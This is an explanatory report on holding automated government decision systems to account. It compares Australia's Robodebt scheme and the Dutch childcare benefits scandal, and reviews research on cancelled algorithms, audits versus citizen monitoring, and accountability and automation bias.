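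The student could avoid the debt by entering her real earnings for each fortnight, but the demands went back as far as 2010, and some employers had closed or would not help. Officials had previously used their legal powers to get such records from employers and banks, and Robodebt saved money by ending this practice. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) reports that the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had been investigating about 20,000 mismatches a year by hand and planned 783,000 interventions for 2016–17.

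Carney argues that Robodebt required people to disprove debts that the law required the agency to prove. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that a cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem.

### Complaints and tribunal rulings

The agency began using the new approach in July 2015, with staff doing the work by hand, and fully automated it in September 2016. About 127,000 people received debt notices from the automated system in 2016. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman received 331 complaints about the system between November 2016 and March 2017, according to an answer to Parliament. Carney thinks many other recipients assumed the agency must be right and paid as quickly as they could.

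People who kept objecting could take their case to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal after two internal reviews. Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, ruled in March 2017 that averaging was unlawful, and did so again in four more cases that year. The Canberra Times reports that in 431 cases from 2016 onwards, the tribunal was not satisfied that debts based on averaging were accurate. It accepted averaging in another 114 cases, but without considering the legal provisions that made averaging doubtful.

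The tribunal could cancel the debt in the case it was hearing, but its rulings did not bind the agency in other people's cases. The agency never appealed Carney's rulings to the tribunal's second level, though it could have if it thought they were wrong. Second-level appeals are public, while first-level hearings were private and the rulings unpublished, so by accepting its defeats the agency kept them from public view. In comments published by the University of Sydney (2023), Carney accused the government of having "gamed" the tribunal.

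An agency can also lose hundreds of cases without its managers learning much from them. The New Daily (2023) reported that a former manager of the agency's appeals branch had not read a key ruling against averaging. She told an inquiry that her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person each year, so the branch could presumably have assigned someone to look for patterns.

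The government did not renew Carney's appointment in September 2017. The inquiry later found too little evidence to conclude that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny. Carney then made his argument publicly. Unlike his rulings, his 2018 article, together with another tribunal decision, prompted the Department of Social Services to ask an outside law firm for advice. In August 2018 the firm's draft advice concluded that averaging was not permissible, but the department neither had the draft finalised nor acted on it.

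### How officials misled the Ombudsman

The Ombudsman opened an investigation in January 2017 and had advantages that most account holders lack. The investigators visited the agency, questioned its staff, received internal documents and had hundreds of complaints to work from. In their report, published that April under Glenn as acting Ombudsman, they criticised confusing letters, missing phone numbers and poor planning. The agency accepted all eight of their recommendations.

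Yet the Ombudsman was "satisfied" that the debts were accurate, based on the information the agency had when it made each decision. By that standard, the 3,900-dollar debt of the student in the example would be accurate because nobody had sent in her payslips. In the report, the Ombudsman warned that averaging could overstate debts when income fluctuated, but did not address whether the law allowed the method.

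The investigators had asked to see legal advice about averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, left the 2014 advice out of the reply to their first request. The second reply included it, but with a misleading explanation. Wilson said that the agency had since changed how it would use averaging, that the law therefore didn't need to change, and that the 2014 advice had concerned a different proposal. The department also withheld the instructions its lawyers had received in 2014, which would have shown that the proposal was essentially the same.

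The Ombudsman had the crucial document and still drew the wrong conclusion, because the department chose what to send with it and how to describe it. An account holder in this position needs a way to check the explanation, such as reading the original instructions or interviewing the lawyer who wrote the advice. It also needs sources that the account giver doesn't control. A month before the Ombudsman's report came out, Carney had ruled against averaging, but the tribunal did not publish the ruling.

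The case is also partly one of forum drift, because deception does not fully explain the failure. Glenn still doubted the department's advice and later said that he should have referred the matter to the tribunal, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023). An early draft of the Ombudsman's report raised the question of legality, but the final version did not. The investigators also did not strictly need the 2014 advice, since Carney had reached his conclusion by reading the Social Security Act.

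The agency also influenced the wording of the Ombudsman's report. InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022) describes evidence that senior officials "effectively co-wrote" it. An agency can reasonably correct factual errors in a draft, but these officials were negotiating how critical the report would be. The agency had paused the scheme in January. It resumed after the report was published, and ministers could cite the report to defend it. The Canberra Times reports that the later inquiry concluded the Ombudsman's investigation "did more harm than good".

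In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) found "significant progress" on the eight recommendations from its 2017 investigation. The letters and the website had improved, but the agency was still using averages to calculate debts. The investigation would nonetheless have counted as fully effective if measured by the share of its recommendations that were accepted.

Paid consultants had no more success. The agency hired PwC in 2017 to advise on the scheme's problems and paid the full price, but never received a final report. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that a senior official had probably told PwC not to deliver one, for fear that it would become public. The minister received a confidential presentation that was about as critical as the undelivered report. The consultants therefore informed the government but gave nobody outside it the means to hold it to account.

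### The Senate and the courts

The Australian Senate began an inquiry in February 2017 and heard from the Ombudsman, charities and people who had received debt notices. In June its committee recommended suspending the scheme, but the government continued it. Carney thinks that the committee came closer to the legal problem than the Ombudsman did, but that its witnesses knew too little about social security law to identify the exact flaw. A second Senate inquiry, which began in July 2019, repeatedly demanded the government's legal advice. Ministers refused to release it, claiming disclosure would harm the public interest.

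The scheme did not face a serious challenge in the Federal Court until 2019, partly because of the agency's own conduct. People normally had to go through the tribunal first, and those who won there had no debt left to dispute in court. Charities that gave legal advice also worried about losing government funding. In early 2019, Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, brought a case for a nurse named Madeleine Masterton, but the agency cancelled her debt before a judge could rule on it.

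The same lawyers then represented Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the agency had taken to pay a supposed debt. The agency cancelled this debt too and returned the money, but it would not pay her the interest, so a legal dispute remained. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. In November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averages alone. Days later it agreed to a court order declaring that Amato's debt had no valid basis.

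Amato's case was about one debt, but unlike the tribunal rulings it was public and the government couldn't easily ignore it. The government had continued the practice through hundreds of private defeats, but stopped when it faced a public one and was advised that it would probably lose. The court did not have to decide a contested legal argument. In 2020 the government began refunding the money. It had wrongly collected more than 750 million dollars from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily.

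Refunds did not compensate people for the years without their money or for the distress. A class action led by Katherine Prygodicz sought more. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of 112 million dollars, including legal costs. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes the payment as interest. Justice Bernard Murphy called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration". But he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful, and preferred to explain it as a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy.

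The later inquiry uncovered evidence not considered in this settlement, including attempts to mislead investigators. The claimants' lawyers appealed against their own earlier settlement in September 2024 and negotiated a further 475 million dollars, more than four times the original amount. The court approved it in June 2026 for about 125,000 registered claimants (Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*). That averages 3,800 dollars each. The inquiry could not award claimants anything itself, but its evidence helped them obtain this larger sum.

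Claimants can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed payments are expected to start in mid-2028. Someone who received a false debt in 2016 and chooses an individual assessment may wait twelve years for compensation.

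### The Royal Commission and the corruption findings

Australians re-elected the government behind Robodebt in May 2019, while the scheme was still running. After that government lost the May 2022 election, its successor set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents. Commissioner Catherine Holmes, a former judge, reported in July 2023. She obtained the emails and legal advice that earlier account holders had lacked. She found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, according to a summary of her report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2023). She also criticised the Ombudsman, the tribunal and the privacy regulator for failing to hinder the scheme.

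The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of them aimed at the gaps between account holders. These would oblige officials to assist the Ombudsman, have the tribunal publish important first-level rulings, and require each budget proposal to include any legal advice on whether the proposal needs a new law. The Commission also wanted the government to consider a body that could audit automated decisions.

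In a sealed chapter, Holmes referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in April 2024 not to investigate. After complaints from the public, the commission's inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. An independent former judge then reconsidered the matter, and an investigation began in April 2025. More than 40 witnesses gave evidence, mostly in private hearings.

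The report, published on 11 March 2026, found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, and that Mark Withnell, a general manager at the agency, had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officials in 2015 by telling them that the proposal would not involve averaging. It found that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct: former prime minister Scott Morrison, who had been social services minister in 2015, and the officials Kathryn Campbell, Catherine Halbert and Annette Musolino.

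The commission referred neither Wilson nor Withnell to prosecutors. They had made important admissions during its investigation, but the law does not allow a criminal court to use these against them, and the remaining evidence was not strong enough to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that anti-corruption bodies can make people answer questions even when the answers incriminate them, but in return those answers can't be used to help convict them.

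The two inquiries disagreed about Morrison. The Royal Commission held that he should have asked why officials no longer thought a new law was necessary, and that he had allowed the cabinet to be misled. The anti-corruption commission said that ministers had to rely on their departments, that Robodebt was one of 51 proposals in his budget submission, and that officials would probably have assured him it was lawful if he had asked. The anti-corruption commission's question was also narrower, because it was investigating corruption and not whether someone had been a good minister.

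Its reasoning is plausible for a single busy minister, but it leaves a problem for political accountability because, as Monash Lens points out, ministers can avoid responsibility by saying nobody advised them. In this case the officials who gave the misleading assurances faced no charges, and the minister who relied on them had done nothing corrupt. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026), the agency took 11,500 dollars from Felicity de Somerville's bank account in 2017, and she told AAP that the lack of consequences was "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

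### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 the authority used a risk classification model, a program that learned from earlier applications to score new ones by how likely they were to contain mistakes. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores. The model's indicators included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International found in 2021 that the officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly.

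The model selected people to check, but officials set the repayments, under a very strict reading of the law. Suppose a parent's childcare cost 12,000 euros and the benefit covered 10,000. If she had proof of payment for only 1,800 of the remaining 2,000 euros, she might have to repay the full 10,000.

Such a rule makes biased selection much more harmful. In an invented example, 10% of 1,000 Dutch parents and 10% of 1,000 foreign parents have made a small mistake. If officials check 5% of the Dutch parents and 20% of the foreign ones at random, they will find about five Dutch families with mistakes and 20 foreign ones. Four times as many foreign families lose a year's benefit, although the two groups are equally careful. Parents could also be falsely accused without the model, because a separate anti-fraud team investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped payments to parents who used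 them.

In 2014 this team stopped payments to hundreds of families who used an agency in Eindhoven. The lawyer Eva González Pérez, whose husband ran the agency, took up their cases and noticed how similar they were. But many parents who appealed lost. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019 and later acknowledged that it had done so for too long. The Australian tribunal had recognised the legal problem early but could correct only individual debts. The Dutch court could have changed the practice for everyone, but it supported the tax authority for years.

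In a report in August 2017, the Dutch National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of 232 of the families and called for compensation, which the authority did not pay at the time. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the authority, had given similar advice a few months earlier. Her managers ignored it, and her memo did not become public until October 2020. As with Robodebt, the agency had received a clear internal warning, but the people who could have forced it to respond did not know about it.

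Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws began reporting on the affair in 2018. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, persistently questioned ministers about it. Omtzigt belonged to a governing party, so party loyalty does not always stop legislators from challenging their own government. In December 2019 the junior finance minister responsible, Menno Snel, resigned.

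In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the tax authority's use of nationality in the risk model was unlawful and discriminatory. No parent could have proved this alone, but the data protection authority had been able to demand the tax authority's records and examine the model's indicators. In December 2021 it fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros. In effect, one part of the state was paying another, and the parents received none of the money.

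A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in public in November 2020. Its report the following month, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed parliament and the courts as well as the government. The cabinet of Prime Minister Mark Rutte resigned on 15 January 2021. At the election two months later, his party came first again and gained a seat, and he remained prime minister. The strongest sanction in Dutch politics had not removed the head of the government. The pandemic dominated that election, so the result doesn't mean voters approved of how the government had treated the parents.

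The government promised at least 30,000 euros to every parent it recognised as a victim. About 70,000 parents had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, and by 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000. At the start of 2026, many were still waiting for decisions on further losses, such as a home or a business. The Dutch scheme faced the same difficulty as the Robodebt settlement. A flat payment is fairly quick but undercompensates the people who lost most, while working out each person's loss can take years.

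### Fixed rules and learning systems

Robodebt applied fixed rules rather than machine learning, and anybody with a calculator could have shown that its averages were wrong for people with irregular work. The account holders that failed in Australia did so because officials withheld information, the tribunal didn't publish its rulings, and the agency treated each defeat as an isolated case, not because the mathematics was too hard. This is relevant to the debate over whether AI's opacity is the main obstacle to accountability.

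An agency can do all of this with a learning system too. For instance, it could tell an auditor that an early warning was about a different version. That excuse would be harder to disprove for a model that actually changes whenever developers retrain it.

Some faults would be harder to prove in a learning model. Every averaged debt relied on the same calculation, so one legal argument could cover hundreds of thousands of people. A learning model may treat two similar claimants differently for reasons that no document records, so lawyers would need data on many people to prove a fault. The Dutch model had a nationality indicator that the regulator could point to. A model without one could still disadvantage foreign parents through related facts, such as income or neighbourhood, and the regulator would then have to test its results.

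Learning systems may also be easier to defend in court. Averaging could not be defended as proof of a debt once a lawyer compared it with the law. A model that only selects people for checks, as the Dutch one did, leaves the final decision to officials, so the agency can argue that the officials caused any harm.

### Did the lessons last?

The Australian government accepted the Royal Commission's recommendations, some only in principle. Officials told the anti-corruption commission that by February 2026 the government had implemented those on legal advice in budget proposals and on assisting the Ombudsman. Progress on automation was slower. In March 2026 the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for a law on how the public service uses automated decisions (*NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, 2026).

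A later case suggests why such a law might help. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other requirements, and its software could cancel their payments. In April 2022 the law changed so that officials had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate in each case, but the software continued to cancel payments automatically. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that 964 people had lost their payments in this way between April 2022 and July 2024.

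In this case the government changed the law but didn't update the process, whereas with Robodebt it introduced a new process without changing the law. The Ombudsman had improved, since this time its report directly addressed whether the decisions were lawful. Far fewer people were harmed. But the cancellations went on for more than two years, throughout the Royal Commission's hearings and for a year after its report, and they had stopped before the Ombudsman published anything. Public attention to Robodebt evidently did not lead officials to check whether this system complied with the law.

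The delays in the table are counted from July 2015 for Robodebt and, for the Dutch case, from 2014, when payments to the Eindhoven families stopped. The Dutch delays are approximate. Later account holders could use what earlier ones had found, which partly explains the order.

| Account holder | Delay | Power used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robodebt** | | | |
| People with debts | 1 year 4 months | Complaints to the Ombudsman | An investigation |
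| Tribunal, Carney's first ruling | 1 year 8 months | Overturning a single debt | The person owes nothing, the scheme continues |
| Ombudsman | 1 year 9 months | Recommendations | Clearer letters, and the scheme resumes |
| Senate, first inquiry | 1 year 11 months | Hearings and a call for suspension | The government refuses |
| Federal Court, Amato | 4 years 4 months | Public declaration that a debt was invalid | The government gives up averaging as the case ends |
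| Federal Court, class action | 5 years 11 months, then 10 years 11 months | Approval of settlements | 112 million dollars, then another 475 million |
| Royal Commission | 8 years | Compelled documents and public testimony | Exposure of the deception, 57 recommendations |
| National Anti-Corruption Commission | 10 years 8 months | Compelled testimony, mostly in private | Two findings of serious corrupt conduct, no referral to prosecutors |
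| **Dutch childcare benefits** | | | |
| National Ombudsman | 3 years | Recommendations | No compensation at the time |
| Journalists | 4 years | Publicity | Pressure in parliament |
| Parents and lawyers, at the Council of State | 5 years | Appeals | The court abandons the all-or-nothing rule |
| Data protection authority | 6 years, then 7 for the fine | Demands for records, a fine | Finding of discrimination, 2.75 million euros |
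| Parliament | 6 to 7 years | Public questioning | The cabinet resigns |
| Voters | 7 years | Election | The prime minister's party wins again |

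## Which account holders have had more effect where they can be compared?

In Australia a public court case ended a practice that an ombudsman had left in place, but two scandals are too few to show which kind of account holder usually has more effect. Three kinds of research offer broader evidence. Researchers have counted algorithms that governments and companies abandoned and recorded who had pressed them to do so. Economists have randomly assigned auditors or citizens to monitor public projects, though not AI systems. Psychologists have tested how people's decisions change when they know someone will question them.

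### Counting cancelled systems

Between February and September 2020, Redden and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab, which studies how governments use data, looked for automated systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled. They asked experts and searched media reports and official documents, and found 61 cases in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States. In 31 cases, public bodies had already used the system. Another 18 were bans or moratoriums that appeared to come before any use, and in the other 12 the system ended during development or testing.

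For each system the researchers noted every factor that had contributed to the decision. These were the most common:

| Factor | Systems | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts within government about effectiveness | 31 | Mostly the account giver itself |
| Civil society critique or protest | 26 | Organised citizens and researchers |
| Critical media investigation | 24 | Journalists |
| Legal action | 19 | Courts or formal complaints in ten cases, city councils in nine |
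| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 | Mostly the account giver itself |
| Critical government review | 12 | Inspectors, audit offices, privacy regulators, special commissions |
| Political intervention | 8 | Politicians |

Adding three rarer factors brings the total to 147, or about 2.4 per system, so most cancellations had several causes. In Canada, for example, media reports about the facial recognition company Clearview AI led privacy regulators to use their legal powers to investigate, and in 2020 the company said it would stop offering its service there. The count doesn't measure how much the journalists and the regulators each contributed.

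The most common factor, doubt about whether a tool works, is also the hardest to interpret. An agency may drop a tool for this reason without anyone holding it to account, but the doubts can also come from outside experts. The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited an independent review of PRECOBS, a program that predicts where crime will occur, and the findings contributed to its decision to drop the program.

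The ranking of courts and politicians depends on how the researchers sorted the cases. Nine of the 19 legal actions were bans by city councils on facial recognition or predictive policing, which most people would call politics. If those nine are counted under politicians instead, the total for courts falls to at most ten and the total for politicians rises to as many as 17. The councils acted after years of campaigning by citizens' groups.

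The figure for journalists is probably too high, because the researchers found some cases by searching the media. If an auditor had quietly persuaded an agency to abandon a model, the search would probably have missed it.

Most importantly, the count leaves out systems that survived. Newspaper criticism contributed to 24 cancellations and court challenges to ten. But suppose newspapers had criticised 240 systems and courts had heard challenges to only 20. The success rate would then be 10% for newspapers and 50% for courts. Nobody can work out the real rates without knowing how many criticised or challenged systems are still running.

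### Campaigns that failed as well as succeeded

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 campaigns against algorithms that governments and companies ran, including algorithms that stayed in use. By the time of writing, the owners had abandoned 24 and were still using 16.

That makes 60%, but it isn't a success rate either, because the researchers chose varied, well-documented campaigns. They also counted an algorithm as abandoned if a single user had given it up. PredPol, a crime prediction program, counts as abandoned because some American police departments stopped using it, although many others did not.

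The campaigns tended to go through six phases, sometimes out of order or more than once:

| Phase | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | People learn that an algorithm exists or does harm | Pittsburgh tried out predictive policing for more than a year before a report made it public |
| Diagnosis | Critics collect evidence | In Missouri, nurses filled in assessments to estimate how a planned algorithm would affect 1,200 home-care patients |
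| Dissemination | The criticism reaches more people | British students protested against exam grades that an algorithm had assigned |
| Dialogue | The owner answers its critics, or refuses to | An executive at an American eating disorder charity accused a user of lying about its chatbot's advice, then retracted this |
| Decision | The owner, a court or a legislature decides what to do | Oregon stopped using an algorithm that screened calls about child abuse |
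| Death | The owner replaces the algorithm, and people may seek redress | British exam boards withdrew the algorithm's grades and used teachers' assessments |

Consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that governments used on people who might not know about them. Someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot can post a picture of it the same day, whereas a housing claimant sees only a figure on a letter. Publicity also made a large difference. Oregon had been running its child abuse pilot for four years when the Associated Press published a story about it. A US senator contacted the department with questions about racial bias, and two weeks after the story the department decided to end the pilot. Private conversations achieved less. When a customer's post about Zoom's virtual backgrounds and darker skin went viral, the company invited him to a call. He came away reassured, but nobody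 else learned what Zoom had promised.

Large independent audits were very effective at persuading owners to stop using their systems, if the auditors could get enough access. Chatbots were easy to switch off, but a state that had built its care budgets around an algorithm first needed a new method and trained staff. Announcing plans early also helped, since some owners then dropped the algorithm before it could harm anyone.

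Most owners who abandoned an algorithm did so by choice. When a court or an enforcement agency had to force them, the process always took much longer, often several years. Lawyers for home-care patients in Idaho worked more than 2,000 hours and spent over $40,000 on experts to get a settlement. New laws banning a technology took far less time than court cases under existing law.

Courts look slow in this comparison partly because they get the hardest cases. An owner who gives in to a newspaper never reaches a judge, so the courts are left with the stubborn ones. Journalists might also have taken years, or failed, with the same owners.

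Giving up an algorithm also did little for the people it had already harmed. Most owners never reconsidered past decisions or paid compensation. The British exam boards did correct everyone's grades after protests, and the Idaho settlement restored patients' original care budgets. But in Arkansas, three people who had sued shared $460,000 while hundreds of others with similar cuts received nothing. Companies that sell such systems often lost only one customer. A month after Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, its maker renamed itself Geolitica and kept selling to other cities.

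Johnson and colleagues worked from public sources, and few owners had explained their decisions. Some may have had financial reasons they didn't disclose. The researchers reviewed incidents only up to the end of 2023, and they caution that their six phases may not fit newer generative systems.

### Auditors and villagers in Indonesia

A randomised trial can show what would have happened without a particular account holder, which case histories can't. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) compared auditors with citizens in 608 villages in Java that were each about to surface a dirt road with a government grant, typically about $8,800. The people running a project could steal by billing for gravel that never arrived or for wages they never paid.

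In 283 villages, government auditors announced before construction that they would definitely inspect the project, when the usual chance of an audit was about 4%. Separately, about two-thirds of all the villages received hundreds of invitations to the meetings where project leaders had to account for the money. Normally the village head decides who is invited and can fill the room with supporters. In half of the villages that received these invitations, they came with an anonymous comment form, and someone read out a summary of the replies at the meeting.

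Engineers dug up samples of each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked about local prices and wages, and Olken compared the estimated cost of each road with the village's accounts to find out how much money was missing. The team also built four short roads to learn how much material is lost when none is stolen.

| What the village received | Money missing without it | Money missing with it |
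|---|---|---|
| A certain audit | 27.7% | 19.2% |
| Invitations | 25.2% | 23.0% |
| Invitations and comment forms | 25.2% | 22.8% |

The gap for audits narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance when Olken looked at roads alone, but passed it when he included extras such as drains and retaining walls. The gaps for invitations and comment forms could easily be due to chance.

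The auditors reduced theft even though they caught few thieves. They reported problems in 90% of villages, but mostly missing receipts and skipped procedures, which would rarely have been enough for a prosecution. Villages that had already been audited once during construction did no better than those still waiting for their first audit, so the threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the audit itself.

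Voters may have made the threat more serious. The auditors presented their findings at a public meeting, and the audits had the most effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. Olken estimates that only about 6% of the money was missing in those villages. An audit cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468.

Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road if the village faced an audit. This may have been another form of dishonesty, with project heads giving their families jobs in place of money, but they may also have wanted workers they trusted.

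Citizens did better against wage theft than the averages suggest. Invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no effect on missing materials, and materials were a much larger part of the budget. Olken thinks this is because labourers who complain about unpaid wages may get the money, whereas those who complain about missing gravel get only a slightly better road that everyone else can use too, so most people would rather leave that complaint to someone else.

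The effect of the comment forms also depended on who handed them out. Missing spending fell by roughly five to nine points when schools sent the forms home with children, but didn't fall at all when neighbourhood heads distributed them. Villagers who got the form from a neighbourhood head also made more favourable comments, even though more money was missing, so the heads had probably chosen people who supported the project.

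### When the auditors are already there

In a paper also titled *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed Olken's data and reached a different conclusion about citizens. They separated villages that were certain to be audited from those that were not. The table shows the average share of money missing. It counts participation only where schools handed out the invitations.

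| | No certain audit | Certain audit |
|---|---|---|
| No extra participation | 30.3% | 19.2% |
| Extra participation | 21.2% | 20.1% |

Without an audit, participation reduced missing money almost as much as an audit did, and Gonzalez and colleagues calculate that it was nearly three times as cost-effective. But it did not reduce missing money any further in villages that were also audited. If the two effects had added up, only about 10% of the money would have been missing in villages that had both.

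The likely explanation is that villagers left the work to the auditors. In villages with an audit, people were less likely to attend the meetings, speak at them or raise problems. But the groups in this table are much smaller than those in Olken's main comparison, and the researchers divided them up years after the experiment. The auditors were also certain to come whatever the villagers did, so the data can't show whether active citizens make auditors lazy.

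If the reanalysis is right, whether auditors or citizens have more effect depends on who already monitors the agency. A claimants' association would make the most difference at an agency that no auditor visits, and an announced audit could lead fewer people to complain.

### Citizen pressure in Uganda

The evidence on citizens is also mixed outside Indonesia. In 2009 Björkman and Svensson published a trial at 50 rural health centres in Uganda. Residents learned how their centre was performing and met its staff to agree on improvements. Fewer young children died, more were vaccinated, and staff were absent less often. VoxDev's *Does bottom-up accountability work?* reports that the benefits lasted for at least four years.

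Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, ran a larger trial modelled on that one, with 187 centres and more than 7,000 households. Patients received slightly better treatment and were slightly more satisfied. But on average the programme had no effect on child deaths or on how many people used the centres, either eight or twenty months later. Residents did not monitor the staff more or put more pressure on them. The programme seems to have improved the staff's work directly, perhaps because they felt watched.

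The results may differ partly because health in Uganda had improved a great deal in the ten years between the trials. In the poorest areas, where the most children had been dying, the newer trial did reduce child deaths. Raffler and colleagues compare six similar health studies and find generally larger effects where conditions had been worse. Among other studies, they list four with weak effects, including Olken's, and six with more promising ones.

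Neither Ugandan trial tested what politicians could do. Greenberg (2022) observes in *Governance, Citizenship, and Accountability* that local politicians in Uganda could monitor health centres but few do, possibly because they hear too little from citizens and have too little training. This looks much like the forum drift of legislators who ignore an algorithm until it causes a scandal.

### What carries over to AI decisions

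The difference between wages and gravel probably carries over best to AI-involved decisions. A claimant who is missing 150 euros a month is like the unpaid labourer, because she gets the money if she wins. A model that is slightly worse for one ethnic group is like the thin layer of gravel, because everyone in the group would benefit from a complaint and each can leave it to someone else. On this reasoning, citizens should do well at challenging individual payments, and auditors at catching small faults that affect many people.

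An agency that runs its own complaints page decides who hears about it and what happens to the replies, much as the neighbourhood heads did with the comment forms. A claimants' association or a library could hand out complaint forms instead.

Measuring the result would be harder. Engineers can dig up a road and check the gravel directly, but an AI model can affect the records used to check it. Busuioc gives the example of an algorithm that wrongly marks a district as high-crime. The police send more officers there and make more arrests, which then appear to confirm the prediction. An auditor who compared the model with the arrest records would conclude that it worked well. The housing payment is easier to check, because an auditor can recalculate the correct amount from the law and the claimant's bank statements.

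The biggest difference is that village officials who stole knew they were stealing, so they could steal less when the auditors announced their visit. An agency whose model counts one-off payments as regular income may not know about the error, in which case it can't simply stop. The threat of an audit could still make the agency test the model more carefully, but this would help only if its tests were good enough to find the fault.

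Audits of AI could also move a problem instead of solving it, as may have happened with the jobs for relatives in Java. If an auditor checks a hiring tool only for differences by race and sex, the employer has little reason to worry about how the tool treats older or disabled applicants.

Finally, an auditor of a road project has one set of people to watch, while an auditor of AI also has to find out what officials do with the model's recommendations.

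### How an audience changes a decision

Psychologists have studied that last problem by making some people justify their decisions and comparing them with people who don't have to. Philip Tetlock, who has worked on this question for decades, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. People become more self-critical if they know before deciding that they will have to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know. They must also feel no pressure to defend something they have already said or done.

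Tetlock attributes this to people avoiding unnecessary mental effort. If an official knows that the minister wants to save money, the easiest course is to approve the lower figure. If she doesn't know who will check the file or what they think, she can't take this shortcut and has to consider several objections in advance. An official who has already signed the letter tends to look for reasons why she was right.

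*Do the Right Thing* similarly finds that managers who had to justify their decisions did not always rely on the most accurate information, and sometimes preferred information that the people they answered to would accept. In an advertising agency, for instance, the research department might favour numbers, while the creative department might favour personal judgement.

This suggests that an account holder's habits may matter as much as its type. Tetlock and Mellers, writing for the US National Academies about analysts, list several habits that could affect what people say or how they think, such as whether the account holder tolerates dissent and whether it examines the reasoning or only the result. A tribunal that always sides with the agency and a campaign group that always opposes it are both predictable. An inspector who picks files at random and has no known preference would fit Tetlock's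 conditions better.

Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock distinguished between answering for the process and answering for the outcome. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* found that forecasters who answered for their process shared knowledge more effectively, which helped observers make more accurate forecasts. Forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than those who answered for process alone. By analogy, someone checking the benefits agency should ask both how officials reached their decisions and how many payments were correct.

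### Following the machine

Accountability can also affect how far people rely on software. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research showing that having to answer to others reduces automation bias, while complicated tasks and time pressure can increase it. In an experiment that Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, people relied less blindly on an automated aid if they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. An official whose manager counts only how many files she closes doesn't have to answer for her accuracy, and if she has four minutes for each file, she is also under time pressure.

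People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice because it comes from a machine. An account holder who punishes officials only when they follow a wrong recommendation could encourage this, and the claimants might be no better off.

Officials may not blindly follow algorithms. In *Human AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report three experiments. In the first, participants read a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction if it came from an algorithm than if it came from a human expert. The second, with 904 people, produced the same result, but participants followed the advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. This effect did not depend on whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human.

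The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. They did not show automation bias either, and this time there was no sign that they followed advice selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more aware of discrimination. If so, the journalists and politicians who exposed it may have improved decisions well beyond the tax authority. But civil servants may differ from the public for other reasons, and we can't tell from a survey how they would treat a real applicant on a busy day.

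Busuioc and Alon-Barkat, in *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, describe an experiment that addresses this more directly. They tell some participants, chosen at random, that they will be accountable for a decision before they make it, then compare how selectively the two groups follow an algorithm. Their abstract gives the design and the hypothesis that accountability reduces bias, but no results. The experiment also compares having an account holder with having none, so it can't show whether an auditor would do better than a minister.

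### Where the evidence conflicts

Citizens and journalists look more influential than official reviewers in the counts, where reviewers contributed to only 12 of the 61 cancellations. In Olken's main comparison, however, auditors had the larger effect. These results are compatible because the counts depend on how often each account holder gets involved, while the trial measures the effect of their involvement. If audits of algorithms are rare, auditors will contribute to few cancellations even if most of their audits succeed.

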